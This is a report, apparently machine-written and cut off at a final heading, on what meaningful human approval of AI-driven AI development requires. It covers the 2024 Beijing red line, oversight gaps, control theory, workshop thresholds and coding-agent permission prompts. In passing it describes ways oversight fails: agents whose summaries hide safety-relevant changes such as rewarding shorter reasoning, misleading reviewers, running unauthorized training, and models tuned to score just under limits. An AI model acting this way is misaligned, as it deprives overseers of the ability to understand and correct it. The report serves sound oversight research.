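# Meaningful human approval of AI-driven AI development

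## What the 2024 red line on self-improving AI asks for and leaves undefined

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the present debate to that argument.

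In 2024 a group of scientists from China and the West made human approval the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable self-improvement by AI, but they did not explain what an approval has to involve. In this report, an approval is a human decision that a piece of AI-produced work, or the next step of development, may go ahead. Self-improving AI was for decades a subject for philosophers and futurists, but leading AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and interpret results. Using AI systems to carry out parts of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems is called AI R&D automation. The cases public by July 2026 were only partial versions of Good's full loop, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. People still choose projects, review the systems' work and approve the next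 step.

### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss the gravest risks of AI. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). About two dozen people signed the resulting statement. The organisers' page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists the signatories. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. None of the Beijing signatories is listed as working at OpenAI,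 Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The proposal is not binding, but the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by the organisers' account.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. Under one of them, an AI system needs "explicit human approval and assistance" to copy or improve itself, and must not "be able to" do either without them. The red line covers exact copies as well as "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The other four red lines concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and deception.

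The phrase "be able to" makes the red line a limit on what a system can do, which is stricter than a rule of conduct. A model that always asks first but could carry on without an answer already violates it. The red line calls for a gate, meaning a point at which work stops until someone gives approval, and the AI system must have no way of opening it alone. "Explicit" means that silence does not count as approval, which presumably also rules out a timer that lets the work proceed when nobody objects.

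"Assistance" is harder to interpret. The signatories joined the two conditions with "and", so a person who only signs off on work that an AI system did from start to finish has not met both. On a strong reading, people must do a share of the intellectual work, and fully automated development crosses the line however carefully a person approves it. On a weak reading, any human contribution counts, so a company's supplying the computers would be enough. The signatories did not choose between the two. As people do less of the work, the choice matters more, and more depends on their approval. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recounts one leading developer's own report that AI was writing more than four fifths of its new code by May 2026.

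The red line defines "itself" only in part. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. The signatories count successors of similar or greater ability, but don't say how much of a successor an AI system must build before it has "created" it. A coding tool that writes a hundred lines of a training program has surely not done so. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and her employer, a policy organisation, sees no settled answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* starts from the observation that developers and researchers agree that a new kind of oversight is needed but have no consensus on what it should look like.

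The signatories recognized that their red lines needed more detail and called for methods to "operationalize" them before any meaningful risk of a crossing arose. They put the burden of proof on developers, who should show by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will stay within the lines. They also asked governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The work was still unfinished in July 2025, when participants in the Shanghai dialogue called for red lines that an international body could help to verify. The World Economic Forum (2025) also gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of what to forbid, but "unauthorized" leaves the same gap as "approval".

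In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at a developer proposes a change to the training recipe, the set of choices about data, settings and rewards with which the company will train its next model. The agent wrote the code and ran the small trials itself, and it reports in a summary that the change makes the model better at programming. A researcher reads the summary and clicks "approve". That click is explicit human approval, and if someone also starts the training run by hand, there is some human assistance too. The red line, as the signatories wrote it, does not distinguish between a researcher who studied the change for two days and one who clicked four seconds after the message arrived.

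### Where in AI development a person can approve something

The recipe change is one of many points at which a person might say yes or no. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities, which are the first four rows below. Training at full scale, use inside the company and release follow.

| Stage | What an AI system can do there | What a person can approve |
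|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Generate, filter and rank research ideas | The question to pursue and its priority |
| Designing experiments | Write and debug code, generate or collect data | The design, the code, the dataset |
| Running experiments | Distribute work over many machines, watch for failures | The computing budget, the system's permissions, repairs during the run |
| Analysing results | Draw charts, find patterns across runs | The conclusion, and whether it justifies the next step |
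| Training a new model | Propose the recipe, monitor the run | The start of the run, its continuation, changes along the way |
| Internal use | Work on the company's own code and research, including the next model | Who may use the model, and what it may touch |
| Release | Help with tests and documentation | Access for customers or the public |

Approvals near the top of the table are many and cover small decisions, while those near the bottom are rare and cover large ones. Neither kind can replace the other. Someone who approves only the release is deciding about a finished model, after dozens of earlier choices have fixed its character. A model can also start work on its successor as soon as the company uses it internally, so requiring approval only at release lets self-improvement continue unapproved before then. The scheme set out by 虎嗅网 has four gates, on capabilities, resources, evaluation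 and deployment. The deployment gate requires human approval for all major changes. The other three limit what the AI system may modify, which resources it can reach and whether it may judge its own work.

Teams can hand some decisions to AI systems without anyone approving the transfer. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A team that habitually follows such a ranking has handed over the choice of research direction in this way.

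### Oversight and the oversight gap

Approval is one part of oversight. By Chan and colleagues' definition, an actor has oversight of AI R&D to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Someone who follows every experiment but can't change anything therefore lacks oversight, as does someone who can halt everything but doesn't know when to.

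They then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is how much people could achieve with the expertise, working hours and monitoring tools that they have. Oversight achieved is how much they in fact carry out, and the difference between demand and achievement is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

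Suppose the invented developer's agents submit sixty changes a week and each takes an hour to examine properly, so demand is sixty hours. Two researchers could spare twenty hours each, which makes capacity forty hours, but a deadline is near and they spend only ten between them. Of the fifty-hour gap between demand and actual review, twenty hours come from a shortage of people and thirty from a decision about priorities. Hiring more reviewers would do nothing about the thirty. In practice, people would dispute the sixty-hour figure because they differ on how much speed or money they would give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

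Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It can free researchers from routine work, giving them time to review, although a company may use that time to make faster progress instead. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and developers can monitor them continuously, which human employees would be unlikely to accept. Better AI tools for oversight may follow, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. Losing sight of the details also does not always mean losing control. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy to programmers who moved from machine-level code to higher-level languages. These programmers lost sight of the details but could still write more complex software that behaved roughly as they intended.

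On the other side, AI systems that do research can produce far more code, experiments and decisions per week than people do. Their results may be harder to understand, and their errors harder to notice. People who no longer do the hands-on work can lose the knowledge they would need to spot a fault, and companies may employ fewer of them. Each decision may also carry higher stakes if one model generation brings a larger jump in ability than it does now. Chan and colleagues propose metrics because nobody yet knows which of these possible effects will prevail. The programming analogy is also imperfect, because compiler bugs are rare, as they note, whereas an AI system may make frequent errors or exploit flaws in how people score its work.

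In Cybernews' *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check in time what AI agents have done. Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to a refusal. People who can give only ten hours of attention to sixty hours of work will tend to do this.

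### When is a person in control?

Support for real human control extends well beyond the people most afraid of AI self-improvement. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, describes the debate as extreme and oversimplified but still calls for humans to remain in control "not just in name but in actual fact". Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have tried to define such control, but for hiring software, factory robots and weapons rather than self-improving AI.

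In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, and they hold that a person provides it if and only if four conditions are met. Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world, which in practice means being able to change what the system does or what results from it. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision situation, including the risks and the actions that would reduce them. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Fitting intentions are those that suit the overseer's role, which means wanting to reduce risk while giving other interests their due. The first three conditions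 together amount to moral responsibility.

Several of their details apply directly to approvals. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody takes account of what the overseer does. They also describe how a system's good performance leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for overseers to turn their attention elsewhere, and after a quiet period carelessness becomes a habit. Accountability can also backfire, because overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may let its output stand if they doubt that they could justify themselves.

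Sterz and colleagues say that the effectiveness of human oversight is a matter of degree, but they don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. They also note an old objection to human oversight, that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts and then appoint those same experts to oversee them. A partial reply is that overseers don't need to be better than the system at its task and only need to notice certain failures, but the evidence Sterz and colleagues review on whether people can do this is mixed.

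The other account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. They borrow other scholars' example of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", who plays a causal role but controls nothing important. They then set two necessary conditions for control.

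*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. Good results so far do not establish it, because tracking also depends on how the system would respond if those reasons or facts were different. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly until researchers found that it was relying on the snow behind the wolves. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. The same test applies to approvals if the reviewer counts as part of the system. The reviewer would have to reject the proposed recipe if it were harmful and approve it if it were sound. A reviewer who approves everything is right about every sound proposal, so the record will not show the failure as long as all the proposals happen to be sound.

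*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The organisation as a whole has the required understanding, but nobody is in control because no one person has both parts of it.

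The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same approval click. Sterz and colleagues ask whether the particular overseer is effective, and a researcher who does not understand the recipe change is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow control to rest with someone further up the chain who understood the process and set its limits in advance. Writers on weapons have a similar dispute. Some insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think it is enough for a commander to have followed a proper procedure beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees understanding merely by requiring it. For AI development, the choice is between approving each change and approving the bounds within which an agent may make changes by itself.

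An approval can satisfy either account and still be unwise. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in full control of it, and a company can approve a reckless training run that it fully understands.

### Five questions to ask of an approval

Between them, these conditions and the definition of oversight yield five questions:

1. What does the person approve?
2. Who approves it?
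3. What does that person understand?
4. Can that person refuse?
5. What does a refusal stop?

It is unclear what a person must approve to have causal power over "the relevant aspect of the world". The researcher in the invented case might approve a specific version of the recipe for one training run, with its data and rewards written out. Or the click might cover "the agent's improvements to training", in which case this week's approval would also cover next week's changes. Even if each approval is specific, twenty small changes, each harmless and approved separately, can add up to a recipe that nobody approved as a whole.

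The second question, who approves, comes from tracing and from fitting intentions. A suitable approver knows the field, is accountable for the result and does not benefit from approving. The researcher may benefit, for example if their bonus depends on the programming score that the agent's change is supposed to raise. Sterz and colleagues illustrate such conflicts with a human resources manager who must monitor a hiring system for unfairness and also fill the post with the best candidate. Sharing the task among a group can also leave a change approved in someone's name but reviewed by nobody, if the researcher assumes that the safety team looked at it and the safety team assumes that the researcher did. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, adds that a motivating and satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely, so they depend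 partly on how a company organizes the work.

Whether the researcher understands the change depends on something the summary left out. Suppose the new recipe also rewards the model for shorter written reasoning, which the company's safety staff read to catch misbehaviour. The researcher would find this by opening the code, asking why the reward changed and repeating one of the trials, but would learn from the summary only that programming scores went up, which is true. These two reviews differ in depth, meaning how much of the work and its supporting evidence an approver examines, and how closely. The source of the evidence also matters. The Beijing signatories devoted a separate red line to AI systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability or likelihood to cross the other lines, and this could easily happen in a summary written by an agent trying to get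 its change accepted. Sterz and colleagues hold that different settings call for different levels of epistemic access, so the depth of review needed will vary.

Whether the researcher can refuse depends on causal power and self-control together. The interface may offer only "approve" and "approve with comments". Probably more often, a "reject" button works, but pressing it means a written justification, a delayed run and a conversation with a manager, while approving takes one click. Sterz and colleagues rightly distinguish such unattractive but real options from pseudo-options. Still, if everyone avoids rejecting because of the trouble involved, the record can look the same as if the button did nothing. Lacking a choice may also affect how overseers see their own part. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful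 choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not show that the participants oversaw the drone any worse, but they suggest that the power to refuse and the effort to understand may be linked.

The last question is whether the process gives the person's decision any effect. In a well-designed process, the training run cannot begin without approval, and if the researcher refuses a change, someone has to answer the reasons for the refusal before the agent may try again. The process fails if the run has already started with the new recipe and the approval is only a formality, or if a refusal blocks only that one submission. If the agent can then send the same change to a colleague who hasn't heard about the refusal, the researcher's decision, however careful, has delayed the new recipe by perhaps an hour.

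## The 2025 expert workshop: approval as understanding of safety-critical details

About a year after the Beijing statement, another group of experts considered what an approver has to understand. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a short paper based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They propose four minimum safeguards for companies whose AI systems do much of the work of AI development, and two thresholds for when the safeguards become important. One of the safeguards is the closest to a criterion for approval, because it concerns what people at a company must understand about how its AI systems are developed.

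### Two thresholds

A developer has reached Threshold One when going without AI agents would set back its work more than laying off half its technical staff would.

Threshold Two is met only if all four of its conditions hold: AI systems could improve rapidly, they could reach catastrophic capabilities, they could do so with less than 100 times the computing power used to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and they would need little human help. A system that rapidly taught itself to play perfect chess would not count, nor would one that needed a thousand researchers to steer it towards something dangerous.

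The limit on computing power is less obvious. It presumably rules out improvement that would have to wait for a huge data-centre construction programme, during which many people could object. The clause matters most if better software alone can greatly improve AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this possibility. In its model, the research effort needed to keep improving AI software grows more slowly than the software improves, so the feedback overcomes diminishing returns. The first systems able to automate AI development fully could then produce far more advanced ones within months on a fixed stock of hardware, and a company could reach Threshold Two without anyone having to approve a new data centre.

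The two thresholds are far apart. A company can pass Threshold One while people still choose every project. At Threshold Two, people have little left to contribute, and a system at that level has already crossed the Beijing statement's red line on the strong reading of "assistance".

### What measuring Threshold One would take

Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, and its agents let them work at 1.5 times the pace they would reach alone. Without the agents, the pace would fall from 1.5 to 1, a loss of one third. Whether laying off 500 people would slow the company more than this depends on what they contribute. If they account for half of the pace, the layoffs would reduce it by 50 per cent, and the company is well short of Threshold One. But if the company is mainly short of computing power for experiments, the remaining 500 people could keep the machines nearly as busy and hold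 the pace at, say, 80 per cent of its previous level. The layoffs would then reduce the pace by only 20 per cent, less than losing the agents would, so the company has passed Threshold One.

More generally, let *m* be the factor by which agents multiply the pace, and *f* the fraction of the pace that survives the layoffs. Losing the agents costs 1 − 1/*m*, and losing half the staff costs 1 − *f*. The company has passed the threshold when

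1 − 1/*m* > 1 − *f*, that is, when *m* > 1/*f*.

If *f* is 0.5, the agents must more than double the pace, but if it is 0.8, a speed-up of just over 25 per cent is enough. There is some reason to think *f* is high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites leading researchers' estimate that all the most brilliant people in the world, working at one frontier company with a hundredth of its computing power, would probably make less progress than the company makes today. If *f* is high, companies may pass Threshold One with fairly modest help from AI.

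A company could hardly measure either number. No company would lay off 500 people just to measure *f*, and the result would depend on which 500. To measure *m*, the company would have to switch off its agents for months while competitors kept theirs. A one-day outage would mostly measure how well the team copes with a surprise. The two numbers also affect each other. Better agents can take over more of the departed staff's work, which raises *f* as well as *m*, unless the agents need those people to direct them.

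Companies can easily count how much work AI systems do, such as the share of code they write or the days of agent work per day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues warn that it is uncertain how these figures relate to research progress, and that the figures have reached their ceiling or soon will. A company whose agents write 95 per cent of its code might lose very little without them if the code was routine. Clymer and colleagues offer indicators for Threshold One but no metric for Threshold Two. It is hard to see how Threshold Two could be measured directly, since the obvious test, letting a system try to improve itself to a catastrophic level, would be too dangerous to run.

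### Four recommendations

Clymer and colleagues attach three recommendations to Threshold One and a fourth to Threshold Two:

1. Developers should fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI systems and how they establish that the systems are safe, even as AI takes over this work.
2. They should have robust tools to detect AI agents inside the company that egregiously misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorized training run.
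3. They should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from capabilities developed through automated research.
4. They should have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems, inside or outside the company, from stealing its critical AI software.

Only the first recommendation deals with the quality of an approval. The second covers work that nobody approved, and the others would matter even if every approval were perfect. The first does not specify which details are safety-critical, what full understanding is, or how much of that understanding people may leave to AI.

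### Understanding the safety-critical details

It is sensible to require understanding only of safety-critical details, because nobody can understand everything about a large training run. At the invented company in the previous section, an agent proposed a training recipe that rewarded the model for shorter written reasoning. The reward is a detail of training, the small trials behind the agent's claim of better programming are a detail of testing, and the safety staff's habit of reading the model's reasoning is part of how the company assures itself that the model is safe. All three are clearly safety-critical, unlike the colour scheme of the results page.

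Safety-critical changes can look routine. For example, an agent might speed up the program that feeds data into training, and in doing so drop every document over a certain length, including most of the examples that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. A reviewer would have to understand this change to know that it is safety-critical. Someone must therefore sort the changes before anyone examines them closely. If an agent does the sorting, a person can carefully review every change they receive and still never see a safety-critical one.

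Work on sorting whole decisions is no further along. Pistillo and colleagues found in November 2026 that it was still unclear which consequential decisions companies had committed to leaving to humans. A classification of AI research tasks by the research institute Epoch AI includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power to a project. It omits deciding whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents, which probably matters more for safety.

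To "fully understand" a detail, a researcher must know not only the facts but also why the detail matters for safety, what might go wrong and what evidence would show that it had. A researcher can know that the new recipe rewards shorter reasoning, and by how much, without seeing that this might make misbehaviour harder to read. A fair check is to ask the researcher what would happen if the reward were twice as large, or what result would have led them to reject the recipe. The summary contains neither answer. This check also connects the recommendation with the tracking condition from the debate on autonomous weapons, because a person who can say what would have changed their mind is at least in a position to respond to it.

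Understanding of this kind cannot require reading everything. Pistillo and colleagues describe a mathematics project in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in, and one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them. In mathematics this need not be a serious problem, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line, as happened in this case, but no such checker exists for the claim that a training recipe is safe.

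So companies will want AI systems to assess the safety evidence too. In principle this could be compatible with human understanding, much as a hospital director can rely on a laboratory without repeating its tests. But the director has independent reasons to trust the laboratory, and people who rely on an AI assessor need such reasons too. They should have tested it on cases where they already know the answer, including cases where another system tried to fool it, and they should understand those tests themselves. Otherwise the first recommendation would be meaningless, because a developer could claim to understand its safety evidence just by asking a model whether the evidence was good.

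By late 2026 that support looked weak. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations, which are meant to show whether a model pursues its developers' intended goals, had recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. AI monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch. Apollo Research has tested some of the monitors by planting failures in records of real agent work, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who check the work after the monitors do.

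They also calculate, from what companies have disclosed, that dedicated human safety review reaches less than 0.01 per cent of internal agent activity. This figure is weaker evidence of inadequate review than it looks, because it leaves out the reading researchers do of some of their agents' work in the ordinary course of a project, and because a tiny sample could be adequate if it reliably contained the safety-critical parts. Pistillo and colleagues quote stronger evidence, a frontier company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The same sentence mentions reliance on models for work that affects the integrity of evaluations. The workshop paper's first recommendation was meant to prevent this situation, and describes it in almost the same words.

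The recommendation has its own gap because it addresses "developers", meaning companies. One engineer may understand the reward, another the tests and a third the safety argument, while the person who approves the run understands none of them. Whether the company then "fully understands" its recipe depends on how the phrase is defined. This arrangement would not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because no single person has both the understanding and the responsibility.

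### Thresholds that oblige nobody

Clymer and colleagues present their thresholds as tools for communication, not as triggers for action. This makes the measurement problem much less serious, because people can agree that a company is roughly at the stage where its agents matter more than half its staff without settling whether *f* is 0.6 or 0.8. This approach also suits safeguards that take a long time to build. A company that began to protect its software against theft only after proving that rapid self-improvement was possible would be starting very late.

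In the workshop paper, crossing a threshold has no consequence by itself. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* describes commitments under which a developer that has not prepared the safeguards for the next level of capability halts work on advancing capabilities until it has. In practice, such a commitment becomes a roadmap of what the company must have ready and by when. If the workshop paper had taken this form, a company past Threshold One whose staff could not explain a training recipe would have had to stop. Its four recommendations call for understanding, detection, disclosure and security, but they do not include a duty to stop. A researcher who says "I don't understand this change" has identified a failure to meet the first recommendation, but the run may still go ahead.

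A purely communicative threshold also depends on people interpreting the evidence the same way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, doubts they will. Experts who disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate or level off start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not resolve their dispute. One expert could read a company's figures as a sign that Threshold Two is approaching, while another reads them as evidence of a useful programming tool.

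### Twenty-five researchers on the risk and on red lines

A few months after the workshop paper, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked AI researchers about a different kind of threshold, the red line, which they defined as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

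The interviews are a source of arguments more than a poll. Ten of the participants came through professional contacts and recommendations, and the others had published or presented work on related subjects, so people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to agree to take part. The first author developed the interview categories alone. For the charts, an AI system, Claude, classified each participant's position from the transcript.

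The headline result in Field and colleagues' abstract is that 20 of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Field (2026) repeats the number in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, get 14 of 25 from the study's own chart by adding those who saw a "serious" risk to those who saw the "primary" one. Stricter wording in the chart cannot explain the difference, because "one of the most severe and urgent" is a stronger description than "serious" and should fit fewer people. The two numbers must come from different classifications of the same interviews. Both are a majority of this group, but 20 of 25 is not a figure to rely on.

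The participants split on red lines. The chart on this question sorts 19 of the 25 into those in favour, those opposed and those unsure. Even supporters saw problems. Some thought compliance would be very hard to verify, or that enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. One said that "self-improvement" is vague and, read loosely, might include a routine improvement to a compiler, the software that turns programmers' code into machine instructions. Another worried that a red line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to help when people need it.

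Little of this was about human approval itself. An optional question concerned a treaty under which AI systems could not copy or improve themselves "autonomously", and the interviewers brought up the Beijing wording only when it seemed relevant. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, many of them without being asked, and almost everyone favoured transparency in some form. Field and colleagues list "maintaining meaningful human oversight" among the common transparency proposals, so the sceptics' alternative reintroduces the notion that the Beijing statement left undefined.

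### Does a more concrete line track the risk less well?

A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit objected that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. A ban on systems that "improve themselves dangerously" addresses the right risk, but nobody can tell when a company has violated it. A ban on systems that score above 80 per cent on a programming test is easy to apply, but it would catch a harmless system that is good at tests and miss a dangerous one that scores 79. A company could also train its model to score just below the limit.

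Threshold One illustrates the problem. In its abstract form, it captures something important, a company's dependence on its agents. But developers can pass a measurable substitute, such as AI systems writing half of the code, without anyone learning how much they depend on the agents or whether the work is dangerous. Another participant warned that if governments had to act on any capability threshold in the near term, such as the automation of AI research, the world might reach it, find that it was "not that big of a deal" and have given up real progress for nothing.

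But the objection applies only to lines meant to predict a catastrophe from a measurement of capability. A rule can instead require people to take certain steps before they proceed, whatever the level of risk. Surgeons, for example, count their sponges before closing a patient to make sure they haven't left one inside, however dangerous the operation was.

The first recommendation could require that, before a company uses a new training recipe, a named person who did not write the summary explain the safety-critical changes without help from an AI system and say what evidence would have led them to refuse. If they couldn't, the company would have to wait to use the recipe. This requirement is concrete enough to check and doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of an intelligence explosion. It also addresses the worry about false alarms, since one would only delay the recipe while someone studies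 the change, not ban a line of research. Bodkin and colleagues argue for a similar gate partly because metrics of automation don't settle how much automation is too much.

Companies could also test whether approvers are doing more than clicking. Pistillo and colleagues propose mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and recording how often approvers reject them. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto luggage screeners' displays. If approvers in the invented company let through nine out of ten planted flaws, that would be strong evidence that their approvals were not meaningful.

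Some of the decoupling still returns. Approvers who suspect a test read more carefully than usual, and testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. A researcher can rehearse an explanation. The company must also decide which changes are safety-critical enough to need an explanation, and the more exactly it defines that list, the easier it is for an agent or a hurried engineer to describe a change so that it stays off the list.

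## Permission prompts in coding agents: approving one action at a time

The smallest thing anyone approves in AI development is a single action by a coding agent, an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands. The agent at the invented company would have taken hundreds of actions, such as opening data files, editing the reward and starting the trials, before it had a training recipe to propose. A permission prompt stops the agent before an action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. People answer so many of these prompts that researchers can measure how well they do it, which is much harder for rare decisions such as approving a training run.

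### From asking every time to allowing everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompted users for permission by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the alternatives to this default.

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to act | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The agent waits for an answer | The user |
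| Allow rules | Actions that match a rule go ahead, and others bring up a prompt | The user, in advance |
| Sandbox | The agent acts freely inside an isolated environment | Whoever set the boundary |
| Auto mode | Low-risk actions go ahead, and an AI model checks the rest | Mostly the AI model |
| Bypass | Everything goes ahead | Nobody |

An allow rule can be as narrow as "run the code formatter", but a rule that allows any Python command allows almost everything, because a Python script can, for example, delete files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some users do this because the prompts irritate them. Of the 16 agent users in the *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) study, 13 used "Always Allow"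 just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

A sandbox removes the need for many prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84 per cent reduction in prompts in Claude Code. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and work that needs network access breaks the isolation.

In auto mode, a classifier, which is an AI model, decides whether to block an action instead of the user. It checks everything except file reads and edits inside the project folder, which people can review later. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The researcher in the invented case, by contrast, saw the agent's explanation but none of its actions. When the classifier blocks something, the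 agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. It is also the default for Claude Code inside the company. So at one leading AI developer, the individual actions of coding agents are now usually either approved by an AI model or not checked at all.

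### A high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts; its earlier engineering post gave 93 per cent. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. An inattentive user approves 93 per cent of the actions at random, so about nine of the harmful ones go through. An attentive user refuses eight of the harmful actions and, by mistake, five of the harmless ones.

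| User | Harmful actions refused, of 10 | Harmless actions refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 0.7 on average | 69.3 on average | 93% |
| Attentive | 8 | 5 | 98.7% |

The attentive user has the higher approval rate. In general, let *h* be the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless actions that the user refuses. Then

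approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*.

With *h* at 1 per cent, a user who goes from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The rate depends almost entirely on *f*, which measures unnecessary refusals. Detecting rubber-stamping therefore requires checking whether the refused actions are bad. Eight of the attentive user's 13 refused actions are bad, compared with fewer than one of the inattentive user's 70.

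The simplest way to test whether people catch bad actions is to plant some. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they answer more of them. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

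Anthropic published these results in its announcement of a product that the results favour. The testers were not working on their own code and lost nothing by approving, and Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands. These are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6 per cent figure applies to an engineer guarding a real database. They explain the decline less well, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session.

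People do reject larger proposals. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones, because many of the rejected plans were presumably just not what the user wanted.

### What a single command leaves out

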